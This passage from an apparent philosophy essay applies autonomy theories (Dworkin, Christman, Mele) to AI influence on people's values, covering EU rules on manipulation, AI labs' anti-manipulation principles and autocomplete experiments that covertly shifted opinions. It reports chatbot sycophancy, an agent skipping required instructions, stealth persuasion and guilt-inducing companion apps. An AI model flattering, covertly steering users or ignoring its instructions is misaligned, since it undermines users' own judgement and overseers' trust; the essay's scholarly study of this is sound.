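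If the Act had applied in Idaho, Kay Tanner's lawyers would have had to show that the chatbot's flattery was a manipulative technique, that it impaired her husband's ability to make an informed decision, and that significant harm was likely. Her fears for the marriage would be relevant because the Act also covers harm to other people. A court could decide all of this without considering whether his mission is his own.

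Another European law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to Dworkin. It regulates "dark patterns" on online platforms, such as making a subscription easy to start and very hard to cancel. Brenncke (2023), in *Regulating Dark Patterns*, quotes the Act's definition, which covers practices that distort or impair people's ability to make autonomous and informed choices "either on purpose or in effect". The definition protects an ability and does not require harm. But Brenncke warns that regulators cannot use an elusive notion of autonomy to decide when to step in. He first extracts a conception of autonomous decision-making from the EU's rules on consumer information, then derives six categories of violation from it, including deception and inducing people to enter contracts without reflection. His list is principled because he settled on an account of autonomy before writing it, an order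 that Dworkin hoped to avoid.

### The laboratories' rules

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character and values the company tries to train into the model. Under the January 2026 version, Claude may change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and good arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

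These rules forbid manipulative techniques whether or not they work or harm anyone. They protect the reasoning by which people reach their beliefs and decisions and, by implication, their values. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking, and accepts reliance on the model where the user would endorse it on reflection. Anthropic therefore combines Dworkin's concern for the capacity to reflect with an appeal to hypothetical reflection, which is closer to Christman's view.

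OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, forbids models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by psychologically manipulating them, concealing relevant facts or selectively omitting viewpoints. The aim is to leave people able to reach their own conclusions and decisions. A model can break this rule without harming anyone, but only if it is pursuing an agenda, and a model that flatters everyone out of habit may not have one. A separate rule against sycophancy covers that case.

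Researchers have written similar lists. The list in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) permits influence through evidence, demonstration and argument, and forbids emotional manipulation and exploiting biases. Most rules spell out only the forbidden side of Dworkin's distinction, but this list also names practices that support people's ability to form their own beliefs, such as presenting several perspectives and encouraging users to check claims for themselves.

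A model may not follow the rules it is given. The Model Spec already forbade sycophancy when OpenAI released the update that coincided with Tanner's conversion. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) documents a more detailed case, from a randomised trial of an AI agent that guided people through reflection. The agent followed its instructions to keep replies short and to run scripts for safety and for ending a session, but it almost never asked the gently challenging questions that its instructions also called for.

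### Six ways to change a woman's mind

Imagine a woman who believes family comes before career. Her father falls ill, and for some weeks she talks to a chatbot about whether to turn down a promotion and move home. By the end she believes career comes first and is content with the change. Whether she passes Dworkin's test depends on how the chatbot changed her belief.

Perhaps the AI pointed out that she would never expect the same sacrifice from her brother. A sound argument like this most clearly passes Dworkin's test, because it works through her own judgement and she could have answered it. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), rational persuasion generally respects a person's autonomy, though it can still be wrong because of the harm it does. If her father suffers, that may justify criticising the advice, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the new value is hers.

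Perhaps the chatbot falsely told her that patients recover faster away from their relatives. If its makers planted the claim to keep her at work, she fails the test, even though she reasoned well from what it told her. An honest error is much harder to judge. It would have affected her thinking in exactly the same way as the lie, but a student does not lose ownership of his politics because a textbook contained a wrong figure. If only the lie subverts reflection, procedural independence depends on the speaker's purposes, which Dworkin's formula does not mention.

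Flattery may or may not subvert reflection. "You are too talented to spend your days nursing" gives her a reason of sorts, but may also make her less willing to examine it. She fails the test if the flattery influenced her by making her less willing to examine the reason, but a transcript will not show whether it did. In the trial of the reflection agent, some participants received about three times as much praise as others and did no worse on any outcome. That is reassuring about their wellbeing, which was the programme's concern, but people can feel well about a value they hold because of flattery. The trial's advice on timing is more relevant here. An agent should not praise an option in the same message that asks the person to choose, because the praise then acts as a nudge. Praise just before her decision may therefore subvert her reflection, even if it would be harmless afterwards.

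Dworkin's test does not settle whether leaving out an option is subversive. The chatbot may never have mentioned, for example, that she could ask to work part-time. Every answer leaves something out, so we cannot call this omission subversive without a view of what she was entitled to hear. Consumer law provides such a view by requiring sellers to disclose particular facts, so Brenncke can treat undermining that information as a violation. But nobody has drawn up a list of facts that a person must hear before deciding how much her family matters.

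Dworkin's test is just as hard to apply to repeated exposure. Suppose the chatbot only mentioned her career, warmly and in passing, in most of its replies. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes such "stealth influence", in which framing and gentle repetition make a course of action feel like the user's own. Dworkin's examples are mostly techniques that someone uses on a particular occasion, and he gives no way to tell how many harmless remarks add up to subversion. Repetition alone doesn't settle the question, since parents repeat themselves too. We therefore can't use his formula to judge continuous, invisible influence unless we can show that it has damaged her thinking in some other way.

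Finally, she may have grown so attached to the chatbot that she could not bear to disappoint it. If she no longer dared to consider moving home, her situation resembles coercive persuasion and she fails the test. Some companion apps encourage this kind of dependence by making users feel guilty for leaving. But people form many of their values in relationships they would hate to lose, and the 1981 formula does not distinguish affection from an inability to disagree. The capacity version helps here because applying it means finding out whether she can still disagree.

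### Measuring the capacity to reflect

*Situating Vulnerability* warns that a user's surface consent is not evidence of autonomy, and the capacity version explains why. Someone who has lost the ability to question a value will agree with it as readily as someone who has questioned it and kept it. Researchers would have to study what people can do with their values. They could ask a participant for the best case against something she cares about, and see whether she revises her view after a good objection and keeps it after a bad one. They would need to test her without AI assistance, before and after months of using AI, and compare her with similar people who had not used it. To meet Vice's objection, they would also need to record how often she reflects without being prompted.

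In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. These are self-reports about work tasks, and checking a summary is different from examining one's values. The survey also cannot show whether people who trusted the AI had become less able to think critically or had just made less effort. Under Dworkin's 1988 definition, only a loss of ability would reduce their autonomy.

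The reflection trial bears more directly on how people settle personal matters. Participants sounded more decided at the end of a session than at the start, which could mean that they had thought the matter through or that they had stopped thinking about it. Pressing people for a decision by asking a second time produced weaker commitments than waiting did.

Some AI influence might increase people's capacity for critical reflection. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* proposes systems that ask "catalytic questions" and support open-ended inquiry instead of nudging users towards a choice. If a year with such a system left people better at questioning their own views, Dworkin would have to count its influence as an improvement, even if it had been continuous. The trial suggests that developers will not build such a system just by asking for it in a prompt.

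The capacity version also gives a sensible way to tell a decent upbringing from indoctrination by its results. A decent upbringing usually leaves a child able to criticise her parents' values, and an upbringing that leaves her unable to do so is indoctrination. We can make this distinction without a record of every conversation she had with her parents, and the same test would work for a chatbot's influence on its users.

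It would miss some cases, however. The brief conversations in the experiment by Teng and colleagues are unlikely to have damaged anyone's capacity to reflect, so a researcher who tested the participants two weeks later would probably have found it intact and their moral judgements still changed.

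## Christman's test and the brainwashed person

A person can keep every ability that matters to Dworkin and still have values that someone else gave her without her consent. Alfred Mele gave the best-known example in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but works less, because after years of thought she has decided that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and then brainwashers, who give Beth the same ranking of values and erase whatever competes with it. Beth now works as many hours as Ann and enjoys them as much. If she asks whether this is a good way to live, she concludes that it is, for the same reasons as Ann.

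Many philosophers want to say that Ann's devotion to her work is her own and that Beth's is not. But both women must get the same result on a structural test. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) thinks that such "psychological twins" may be the most compelling argument for a historical test.

Some defenders of structural tests accept that the twins are on a par. According to Talbert's *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (2009), Frankfurt continued to insist on this in reply to his critics. Talbert agrees with him about responsibility. He discusses another of Mele's stories, in which manipulators turn a woman into a psychological duplicate of Charles Manson. Talbert thinks that if she then injured someone out of malice, the victim would have good reason to resent her, wherever the malice came from. He may well be right, but we can still deny that she governs herself, as we could with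 an addict whom someone else had made willing.

Others look for a hidden difference between the twins. The philosopher David Shoemaker suggests that a victim of mind control cannot reflect critically on the implanted motives or alter them. Weimer replies that a manipulator can leave this ability intact and make the new values so central to the victim's identity that she judges everything else about herself by them and rarely thinks to judge them. Beth is such a victim. She can reflect as well as Ann can, so she would pass a test of Dworkin's capacity, even though the brainwashers chose the values she uses to judge herself.

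Requiring a person's values to fit together over her whole life does not help either. In a note to *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman points out that a victim of thorough conditioning might develop for decades just as her brainwashers intended.

Real victims of brainwashing seldom remain as competent as Beth. In *Unlearning Agency*, Metz discusses the Heaven's Gate cult, several of whose male members volunteered for castration, and argues that cults undermine or destroy a person's sense of self and her competence as an agent. A process like that can fail Dworkin's test because of the damage it does. Mele's story is artificial because it leaves Beth's competence intact, but this isolates the importance of her history.

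### Bypassing

Philosophers also disagree about why manipulated people seem unfree. Sripada writes in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* that incompatibilists think we are responding to the victim's lack of ultimate control over her actions, and many of their opponents think we are responding to damage to her psychological capacities. Neither explanation fits Beth well, because Ann may also lack ultimate control and Beth's capacities seem undamaged.

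Mele's own explanation is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for control over her mental life when they gave her new values. These include the capacities to assess and revise her values rationally and to come to identify with a value through informed reflection. Beth had used these capacities to arrive at her old way of life.

In Mele's theory, bypassing disqualifies a value only if it also leaves the person practically unable to shed the value. This means that her own psychology keeps her from creating the conditions in which she could give it up, and those conditions will not come about in any other way. Beth is in this position because the brainwashers removed whatever might have led her to reconsider. Mele makes an exception for bypassing that a person arranges for herself, such as when Christman's smoker pays a hypnotist. He makes another for someone who already had values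 that would support identifying with the new one, as long as those values were not themselves implanted and impossible to shed.

Under these conditions, most of an ordinary upbringing is compatible with autonomy. Parents often bypass a small child's judgement, but a grown woman who could give up the politics they taught her if she saw reason to is not stuck with them. An attachment to honesty that she acquired at three and could not now give up is a harder case. Mele says the bypassed capacities may be "relatively modest", so the verdict depends on how much control a three-year-old has over her mental life.

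The theory is also lenient towards much AI influence. A participant in the experiment by Teng and colleagues may have left with a harsher view of nepotism. The chatbot argued with her, so it probably did not bypass her judgement. Even if it did, she could probably change her mind again after a good conversation with someone else, so Mele would not count her as stuck with the new view.

Mele holds that how a person acquired a value can disqualify it as autonomous, whatever she thinks of that history. Christman gives more weight to the person's own reaction to it.

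### The test of 1991

Christman proposed a historical test before Mele published the story of Ann and Beth. Christman's example was a woman who returns from a stay with a cult and "mindlessly mouths the credo of the sect". According to Ian Jennings's thesis *The Concept of Autonomy* (1996), Christman thinks that what troubles us is how she acquired her new beliefs. Many people hold bizarre religious beliefs without making us doubt that the beliefs are theirs.

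Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman set. In plainer words, a desire is a person's own if:

1. she did not resist its development when she was paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
2. her lack of resistance did not result from factors that "inhibit self-reflection"; and
3. her reflection was "(minimally) rational" and free of self-deception.

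Minimal rationality means avoiding manifest inconsistency, such as acting on a contradiction or a logical mistake among beliefs one could easily bring to mind. A person does not need to know all the relevant facts or have fully consistent beliefs, which hardly anyone has. Christman kept this standard low because he objected to objective standards of reflection and because he shared Isaiah Berlin's political fear that people who equate freedom with reason will feel entitled to bully others in the name of their "real" selves.

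With these conditions, Christman can answer the regress problem that troubled Frankfurt. The regress starts only if a person's approval needs a further desire to make it authoritative. Christman instead requires the approval to be self-aware and minimally rational, and no higher-order desire has to confirm that it meets this requirement. He accepts that some people cannot see their own motives without therapy, and says that they need therapy to be autonomous.

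This version of the test gives the expected result for Beth because it depends on how she would have reacted while she still had her old values. She had already turned the dean down, and she would have fought the brainwashers if she had noticed what they were doing, so her new devotion to philosophy fails the first condition.

### Why Christman revised it

In his 1993 paper, Mele attacked the test with a case about addiction. Alice, an addiction researcher, decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so that she can experience the effects herself. She later realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she had believed and judges that she should get rid of the desire at once, but by then she can't. Because Alice never resisted the development of her craving, it is her own by Christman's conditions for as long as it lasts.

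Mele concluded that developing a desire autonomously is different from possessing it autonomously later. He proposed that a person possesses a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge that she ought to. Merely having a contrary desire does not show a loss of control. He imagines a sprinter who has learned to ignore spectators' prank shouts at the starting line. A shout may give her a fleeting wish not to run, but when she runs anyway she is following her own policy.

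In his reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman conceded that he had focused too narrowly on desires, because people can also be autonomous with respect to values, character traits and tendencies. He suggested that defects of motivation have more to do with positive freedom, meaning a person's power to put her desires to good effect. That is a fair answer to a complaint about weak willpower, but Alice's difficulty is that she still has a craving she has rejected, and the question seems to be whether that craving is hers.

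The reply also raises a problem that Christman himself had noticed. He wrote that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of the "crotchety old teacher" who taught him. A boy who fought his teacher at every lesson resisted the development of his love of music, but it would be strange to tell him as an adult that the love is not his own. Alice's case is the reverse, since she welcomed the process and came to reject its result. In both cases, the person's present attitude to the desire seems to matter more than whether they went along with its development.

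Christman therefore based the test on a person's present attitude to a value in light of how she came to hold it. She may have a quite different attitude to the history itself. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman writes that someone can think her upbringing was too restrictive and still accept how she turned out. He contrasts her with a woman who is devoted to revolutionary politics only because kidnappers once tortured her, and who has suppressed the memory. If this woman would disavow her devotion on learning its cause, her autonomy is in question.

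The fullest version appears in Christman's 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, reproduces its five conditions. They concern a person's "basic organizing values and commitments", and a value of this kind is autonomous if:

1. she is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of it;
2. she has a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives;
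3. we imagine her reflecting on it at length, "over a variety of conditions" and in light of an adequate description of how it arose;
4. after this reflection she would not be alienated from it, in the sense of feeling and judging that it has no place in an "acceptable autobiographical narrative"; and
5. no reflection-distorting factors would constrain the reflection.

Conditions one and two concern competency, and the others set out the requirement of non-alienation. Only the third refers to the past.

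Christman's focus on organising commitments suits the question better than his original focus on desires. A person can tell whether a wish for toast is her own without considering her life story, but a career or a religion may make sense only as part of that story. The test requires reflection under varied conditions so that a passing mood doesn't decide the result. It also requires the history to be "adequately described", because the same events can sound harmless or sinister depending on the description. "My parents taught me their faith" and "my parents frightened me into believing" might both be true of one childhood, and a woman who heard only one of them might react very differently from a woman who heard both.

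The appeal to a life story also allows for conflict and change. A doctor who was once a soldier may find some of his old values hard to reconcile with his new ones, but still recognise both as part of one life.

Alice's craving fails the new test because she already wants to be rid of it. The test does not require that people be able to give up every value they hold. An inability to change counts against a value only if the person is also alienated from it. Weimer quotes Christman's remark that we are often in states we cannot revise "without tremendous pain, effort, or even outside assistance". Martin Luther reportedly said that he could do no other than stand by his reforms, and few would conclude that his convictions were not his own.

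Weimer thinks that keeping a value autonomously also requires the ability to notice when new evidence calls for giving it up. Suppose Luther had seen solid evidence that a translator had forged the biblical passages he relied on. If his commitment had made him unable to take this in, we might doubt whether he controlled that commitment. Christman's requirement of a general capacity for reflection does not obviously cover such a case, since someone can reflect well on everything except one conviction they cannot question.

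### Non-alienation instead of identification

Christman avoids the word "identification" because it can mean either acknowledging a trait or approving of it, an ambiguity that Killmister's Sally brought out. He thinks acknowledgement is too weak a requirement and wholehearted approval too strong, and he intends non-alienation to fall between them. He writes that everyone has some inner conflict and that "ironic acceptance" of it may even be healthy. An alienated person, by contrast, feels the trait as a constraint, as if an outside force were acting on her, and wants to change it or at least resist its effects.

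Sally would probably pass this test, since she does not want to repudiate her fear of flying. So would a father who finds his devotion to his local football team ridiculous but would never consider giving it up.

Alienation is partly a feeling, which makes the test less intellectual than its predecessors. Someone might reason through a value, find no fault with it, and still feel trapped by it. Killmister doubts that this is enough to rescue the approach. In what she calls Woody Allen cases, a person's alienation is itself authentic, and she argues that these cases pose the same difficulty for theories based on non-alienation as for theories based on endorsement.

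### A childhood faith, step by step

The test is easiest to follow when applied to an ordinary value. Ellen is a forty-year-old nurse whose parents raised her as a Methodist. She goes to church on Sundays, gives away a tenth of her pay, and has never asked herself why she believes.

We begin by picking out Ellen's religious commitment. She could not step outside her whole character at once, so she examines this part of herself while relying on the rest, which Christman calls piecemeal reflection. We also check that she is competent. She can make plans based on her faith and carry them out, and she can think critically about herself, as she did when she decided that she drank too much.

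Someone then has to describe how the faith arose. Ellen's parents took her to church before she could talk, and nearly all her friends went there. When she was seven, a Sunday-school teacher told her that children who doubted went to hell, and she slept badly for weeks. An adequate description must include the teacher's warning as well as other influences on her faith.

We now imagine how Ellen would respond to her faith if she thought about this for a long time and in different circumstances, perhaps after a moving service, halfway through a terrible night shift, and during an argument with an atheist colleague. If she were furious with the teacher but found that her faith had come to rest on other things, and that she could not make sense of her life without it, the faith would be her own. If she realised that she had kept going to church out of the same old fear, felt the faith as a restraint,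 and wanted to be free of it, it would not be her own, even though she is perfectly comfortable with it now.

Finally, we ask whether anything would distort Ellen's reflection. Christman means factors that guarantee a particular result, such as drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation that keeps a person from considering alternatives, and an education that gives a person little chance to raise questions. If the thought of hell would still frighten Ellen too much for her to take unbelief seriously, her acceptance of her faith would not count.

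Ellen does not have to do any of this reflecting for her faith to be her own today. It is enough that she would now respond in the right way if she did. Her past matters only as something for her to respond to, so her sister, who had the same childhood, might get the opposite verdict. The test can therefore show that a particular woman's upbringing left her with a value that is not hers, without showing that religious upbringing or indoctrination always does this.

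The same procedure would apply to Travis Tanner's mission, although it is much less clear what history anyone could give him.

### Reflection that never takes place

Ellen can pass Christman's test without ever examining her faith. A reviewer of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this too extreme, because people could spend their lives in "the deepest dogmatic slumber" and still be fully autonomous in Christman's sense. The reviewer thinks autonomy requires at least some actual reflection.

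Christman does not require people to question their deepest commitments in order to be autonomous, because questioning a commitment can weaken it. He describes a woman who tells her husband at breakfast that she has been reflecting on whether their relationship is worth her while. Even if she has decided to commit herself more strongly, the news may shake the marriage. A person's own devotion can also weaken because they have started to question it. If autonomy required such questioning, some people would have to damage their commitments to show that they owned them.

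Christman seems right about individual values. Ellen's kindness to her patients is surely hers even if she has never wondered about it. The reviewer's demand is more plausible as a claim about a whole life. A woman who never reflected on anything would hardly be governing herself, even if her values would have survived reflection.

The review also argues that hypothetical reflection lets other people judge whether someone is autonomous. If the verdict depends on what Ellen would conclude, outsiders can reach it without asking her, which conflicts with Christman's insistence that people should speak for themselves in politics. In practice, a company accused of manipulating its customers could reply that they would not mind if they knew how its product worked, and a regulator could answer that they would mind very much, without either having asked the customers.

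We can often reduce this danger by carrying out the reflection instead of imagining it. If Ellen is willing, someone can tell her the history and see what she says. Her answer wouldn't be conclusive, since she might be tired or eager to please, but it would be better evidence than an outsider's guess.

Christman admitted in 1993 that hypothetical tests have a further weakness, because irrelevant accidents can affect what a person would do in an imagined situation. Ellen might reject her faith only because we imagined her reflecting in the week after a quarrel with her minister. The later requirement that she reflect under a variety of conditions handles small accidents like this, since one bad week no longer decides the result. But it doesn't tell us whether her faith passes the test if she would keep it in six sets of circumstances and repudiate it in four others.

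Reflection can also produce the alienation it is meant to detect. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is in love with his cousin Sue but still married to Arabella. When Jude reflects, his strict Christian upbringing leads him to misdescribe his love as a friend's concern, and this alienates him from the feeling that is most his own. Christman could call the upbringing a reflection-distorting factor, but it is hard to see how we would establish that without first deciding that Jude's love represents him better than his sense of duty does.

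Ordinary self-deception is also a problem for Christman's test. Psychologists have found that people routinely mistake the causes of their own behaviour. They credit themselves with their successes, blame circumstances for their failures, and look for flaws in evidence that makes them look bad. Christman accepts these findings but replies that his test does not require accurate self-knowledge. It depends on whether a person would repudiate her motives as they appear from her own point of view. He argues that people have the authority to speak for their values because it is up to them what to be committed to, and that they would keep this authority even if someone else understood them better.

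This defence works well for politics but less well for a test that depends on history. A proud man who learns that flattery produced one of his convictions will probably dispute the evidence. If we treat his defensiveness as a distorting factor, hardly anyone's reflection will qualify, but if we treat it as normal, learning the history will seldom alienate people from their convictions. Christman concedes that his condition about distortion needs refining because all of us reflect in distorted ways, and the usefulness of his test depends a good deal on how he would refine it.

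### Mild and deep alienation

Quante argues that non-alienation, which Christman uses in place of identification, is also ambiguous. Alienation can be mild, where a person does not wholeheartedly affirm a trait, or deep, which for Quante means a rejection so violent that it destroys her unity as a person. Christman's texts support more than one reading. He says that alienation involves "feeling constrained by the trait and wanting decidedly to repudiate it", but also that an alienated person cannot present even a minimally settled sense of herself to others.

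If mild alienation disqualifies a value, the test is about as demanding as the requirement of wholehearted approval that Christman wanted to avoid. If only deep alienation does, almost anything short of a breakdown passes. Quante considers the second reading more charitable but objects that it sets the threshold too low.

Most real judgements fall in between. People approve of a trait with reservations, find it unimportant, put off making up their minds, or dislike it without breaking down. The man who came to care much more about money after months of talking to a chatbot might complain to his wife about the change but do nothing about it. Quante objects that Christman gives no criterion for deciding whether such a man is autonomous.

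That is true of what Christman wrote, but the problem looks fixable. Wanting decidedly to repudiate a trait is more than having reservations about it and much less than a breakdown. If Christman kept to this definition and dropped the remark about an unsettled sense of self, this man would pass, because he grumbles but has no firm wish to change. Two interviewers might still disagree about how firm the wish has to be, but they could at least ask him the same questions, such as whether he would take an easy chance to be rid of the trait and how much he would give up to do so.

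Quante's deeper objection is that a negative judgement about a trait is itself an exercise of autonomy, so it cannot show that autonomy is missing. A woman who examines her own bad temper, condemns it and works to control it seems to be a model of self-government. Quante thinks that if anything undermines her autonomy, it must be her inability to get rid of the temper, or a conflict so severe that she can no longer act.

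Part of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish the woman's autonomy from the autonomy of her trait. She governs herself when she condemns her temper, but when she shouts at her children she is not acting on a motive she accepts as her own. Christman can say both, since his conditions apply to one value at a time.

Quante proposes that we stop looking for a complete set of conditions. We should presume that people are autonomous and withdraw the presumption only when someone gives sufficient reason to doubt it in a particular case. He calls this a default-and-challenge model. It fits the way courts and doctors treat adults, and it is consistent with the principle that most people have basic autonomy. But the presumption gives little protection against influence that nobody notices, because nobody will raise a challenge. And when someone like Kay Tanner does raise one, we still need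 a test of whether she is right.

### The values a person reflects with

Beth's case shows what Christman's theory lost when he revised it. Suppose we tell her everything about the dean and the brainwashers and give her unlimited time to reflect. She has to judge what she hears by the values the brainwashers gave her. She may well be furious with the dean, but she may also say that she used to waste her gifts and is glad to have stopped. Her attitude is then the same as that of the pianist, who hates what his teacher did to him but loves to play. Christman changed the test so that a person could resent how they acquired a value and still hold it autonomously, which means Beth can pass it too.

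Weimer concludes that the revised test will have trouble with psychological twins in general, because a person's present mental structure determines how she would respond. Ann and Beth would hear different histories, so their responses might differ somewhat. But a theory that relies on Beth being horrified by hers must assume that the brainwashers left some of her old values intact. The revised test therefore has the same defect as Frankfurt's, since more thorough brainwashing makes Beth more likely to pass.

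Christman might appeal to his fifth condition and say that the brainwashing distorts Beth's reflection. But Ann reflects with the same values and just as carefully, so if only Beth's reflection is distorted, the reason must be where her values came from. Christman would then be disqualifying those values directly because of their origin, before Beth had any chance to respond, even though his theory centres on her response.

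Quante reaches a similar point by asking which standards we use when we imagine someone reflecting on a value. If we use her own, whatever corrupted the value may have corrupted those standards too, in which case she will approve of a value that ought to alienate her. If we use the standards of a sensible person in general, the verdict no longer depends on her own point of view.

One response is to give the reflecting self its own history test, as Hyun (1999) does in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*. He argues that because indoctrination can also reach higher-order desires, a person must first have authentic values, with a causal history free of coercion and manipulation. Beth fails this test, but the test also brings back Dworkin's problem, because we again need to know what counts as manipulation. Mele's idea of bypassing could help, since it describes what the brainwashers did without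 relying on the word "manipulation". It would help less with a chatbot that persuades a user over many months, partly with reasons and partly with charm.

Another possible solution is to bring back the 1991 question and ask about the earlier self as well as the present one. Beth's earlier self would have resisted, which seems a good reason to doubt her new values. But an earlier self's resistance isn't enough to show that the new values aren't the person's own. For example, a friend might argue a man out of the contempt for foreigners he grew up with. The man would have refused to have those conversations if he had seen where they were leading, but his new tolerance is no less his own.

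We can distinguish the two cases by asking whether the earlier self accepted the method of change, regardless of the result. The man already accepted that a friend may change his mind by arguing with him, but Beth never accepted that a dean may change hers by hiring brainwashers. This seems to be the most promising repair to Christman's theory, because it still relies on the person's own judgement, as it was before the influence affected her. The repair may fail for a girl whose parents raised her in a cult, since she may accept the cult's methods from the beginning. For her, we would still have to rely on Mele or Hyun.

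Gradual change creates a different difficulty, because there is no single earlier self to ask. Suppose we had described each coming week to the woman whose concern for privacy faded over a year of convenient suggestions. She might have agreed every Monday, since each week brought only a few harmless tips, but she would have refused if we had described the whole year to her in January. Both descriptions are accurate, so Christman's requirement of an adequate description has to determine which one she should hear. The description of the whole year is more adequate, since no single week explains why her view changed. But under the 2009 test she would hear it in December, with the values she has by then, and might regret none of it.

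## A writing assistant that shifts opinions unnoticed

Gradual influence is hard to judge partly because nobody sees it happening. Experiments with writing assistants let researchers study unnoticed influence separately from gradual influence. The influence lasts only a few minutes, most of the people it affects do not notice it, and the experimenters know exactly what they did.

### The experiment of 2023

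Email programs and word processors now commonly suggest how to continue a sentence. Earlier research had indicated that biased suggestions could affect reviews of films and restaurants. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to test whether they could change people's opinions on a public issue.

The researchers asked 1,506 American adults to write at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, that showed a suggested continuation in grey whenever they paused for a second or two. They could press a key to accept its words, request a different suggestion or keep typing. The software secretly instructed the model to explain why social media is good for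 society for half of these people, and why it is bad for the other half. It repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the suggestions tended to follow the writer's view when the writer argued strongly for the other side.

A separate group of 500 people judged the posts sentence by sentence. Participants who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Paid volunteers' willingness to accept convenient text may not fully explain this, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side.

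Their stated opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 35% of the unassisted group said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who used the favourable assistant. The critical assistant moved opinion about as far the other way. Both shifts were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a small effect.

Few people noticed that the assistant's suggestions favored one side. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. About 20% of those who disagreed thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, compared with 34% of those who agreed.

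Jakesch and colleagues asked participants only after the writing task what they had thought before it, because asking in advance might have made people feel committed to their answers. The assistant had shifted these recalled opinions too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people apparently remembered their old opinion as closer to the new one than it had been.

### Follow-ups and failed warnings

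In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and several members of the same team published two further experiments, with 2,582 participants, in the journal Science Advances. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people in one experiment wrote about standardised testing in education, some with an assistant that favoured it. Those who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing and moved less, so the arguments alone cannot fully explain the shift.

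In the other experiment, the team recorded participants' opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the opinions of those without one did not change. The team warned some people beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who had AI support called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

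Noticing a bias on their own may not protect people either. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), 54% of people who used a biased model recognised that it was biased, but recognising this did not reduce its effect on them. Knowing more about AI gave some protection, at least to Democrats discussing topics that conservatives support, though participants rated their own knowledge.

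Warnings have worked better on a different kind of task. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people play clinicians who diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. A biased AI advised them at first, then they made diagnoses alone. Those who had read a warning about AI errors and biases picked up less of the bias, but they still made more mistakes than people who never had the AI's help.

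The difference may be that anyone can look at the cells again and see that the AI got a sample wrong, whereas a one-sided assistant's suggestions can all be true. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an assistant like the one from 2023. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". A warning might make such a person examine each suggestion more carefully, but that would not bring up the points the assistant left out.

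These experiments measured opinions shortly after a single exposure, and nobody knows whether the shifts last. Jakesch and colleagues also deliberately used a strong tilt and a topic on which few people have entrenched views. An opinion about standardised testing is not a value in Schwartz's sense, and even someone who has moved half a point on the death penalty may care as much as before about mercy and retribution. The experiments are still useful for comparing theories of autonomy because we know more about what caused these shifts than we ever will about changes in ordinary life. If we cannot use a theory to judge these shifts, it is unlikely to work better for a value that changed over years for reasons nobody recorded.

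### Three verdicts on one participant

Imagine a participant called Nora, who is unsure about social media when she begins to write. The favourable assistant suggests a sentence saying that social media keeps distant relatives in touch. She accepts it and adds a story about her sister in Chile. In the survey, she answers that social media is good for society.

Frankfurt's test depends on whether Nora now wants this opinion to guide her, for example when her son asks for an Instagram account, and whether she has any inclination to change it. She can answer both questions herself. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed saw a departure from "my original neutral stance" but "was fine with it", which is close to what Frankfurt means by satisfaction. If Nora feels the same, her opinion is her own, regardless of what the experimenters know.

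Dworkin's test depends on what the suggestions did to her thinking. Bhat and colleagues reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that suggestions were on screen for about 110 of the 250 seconds people spent writing with the assistant. Their interviewees often stopped looking for ideas of their own and started judging whether they agreed with the assistant's. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it. They judged the suggestions for themselves but had no say in which ones they saw.

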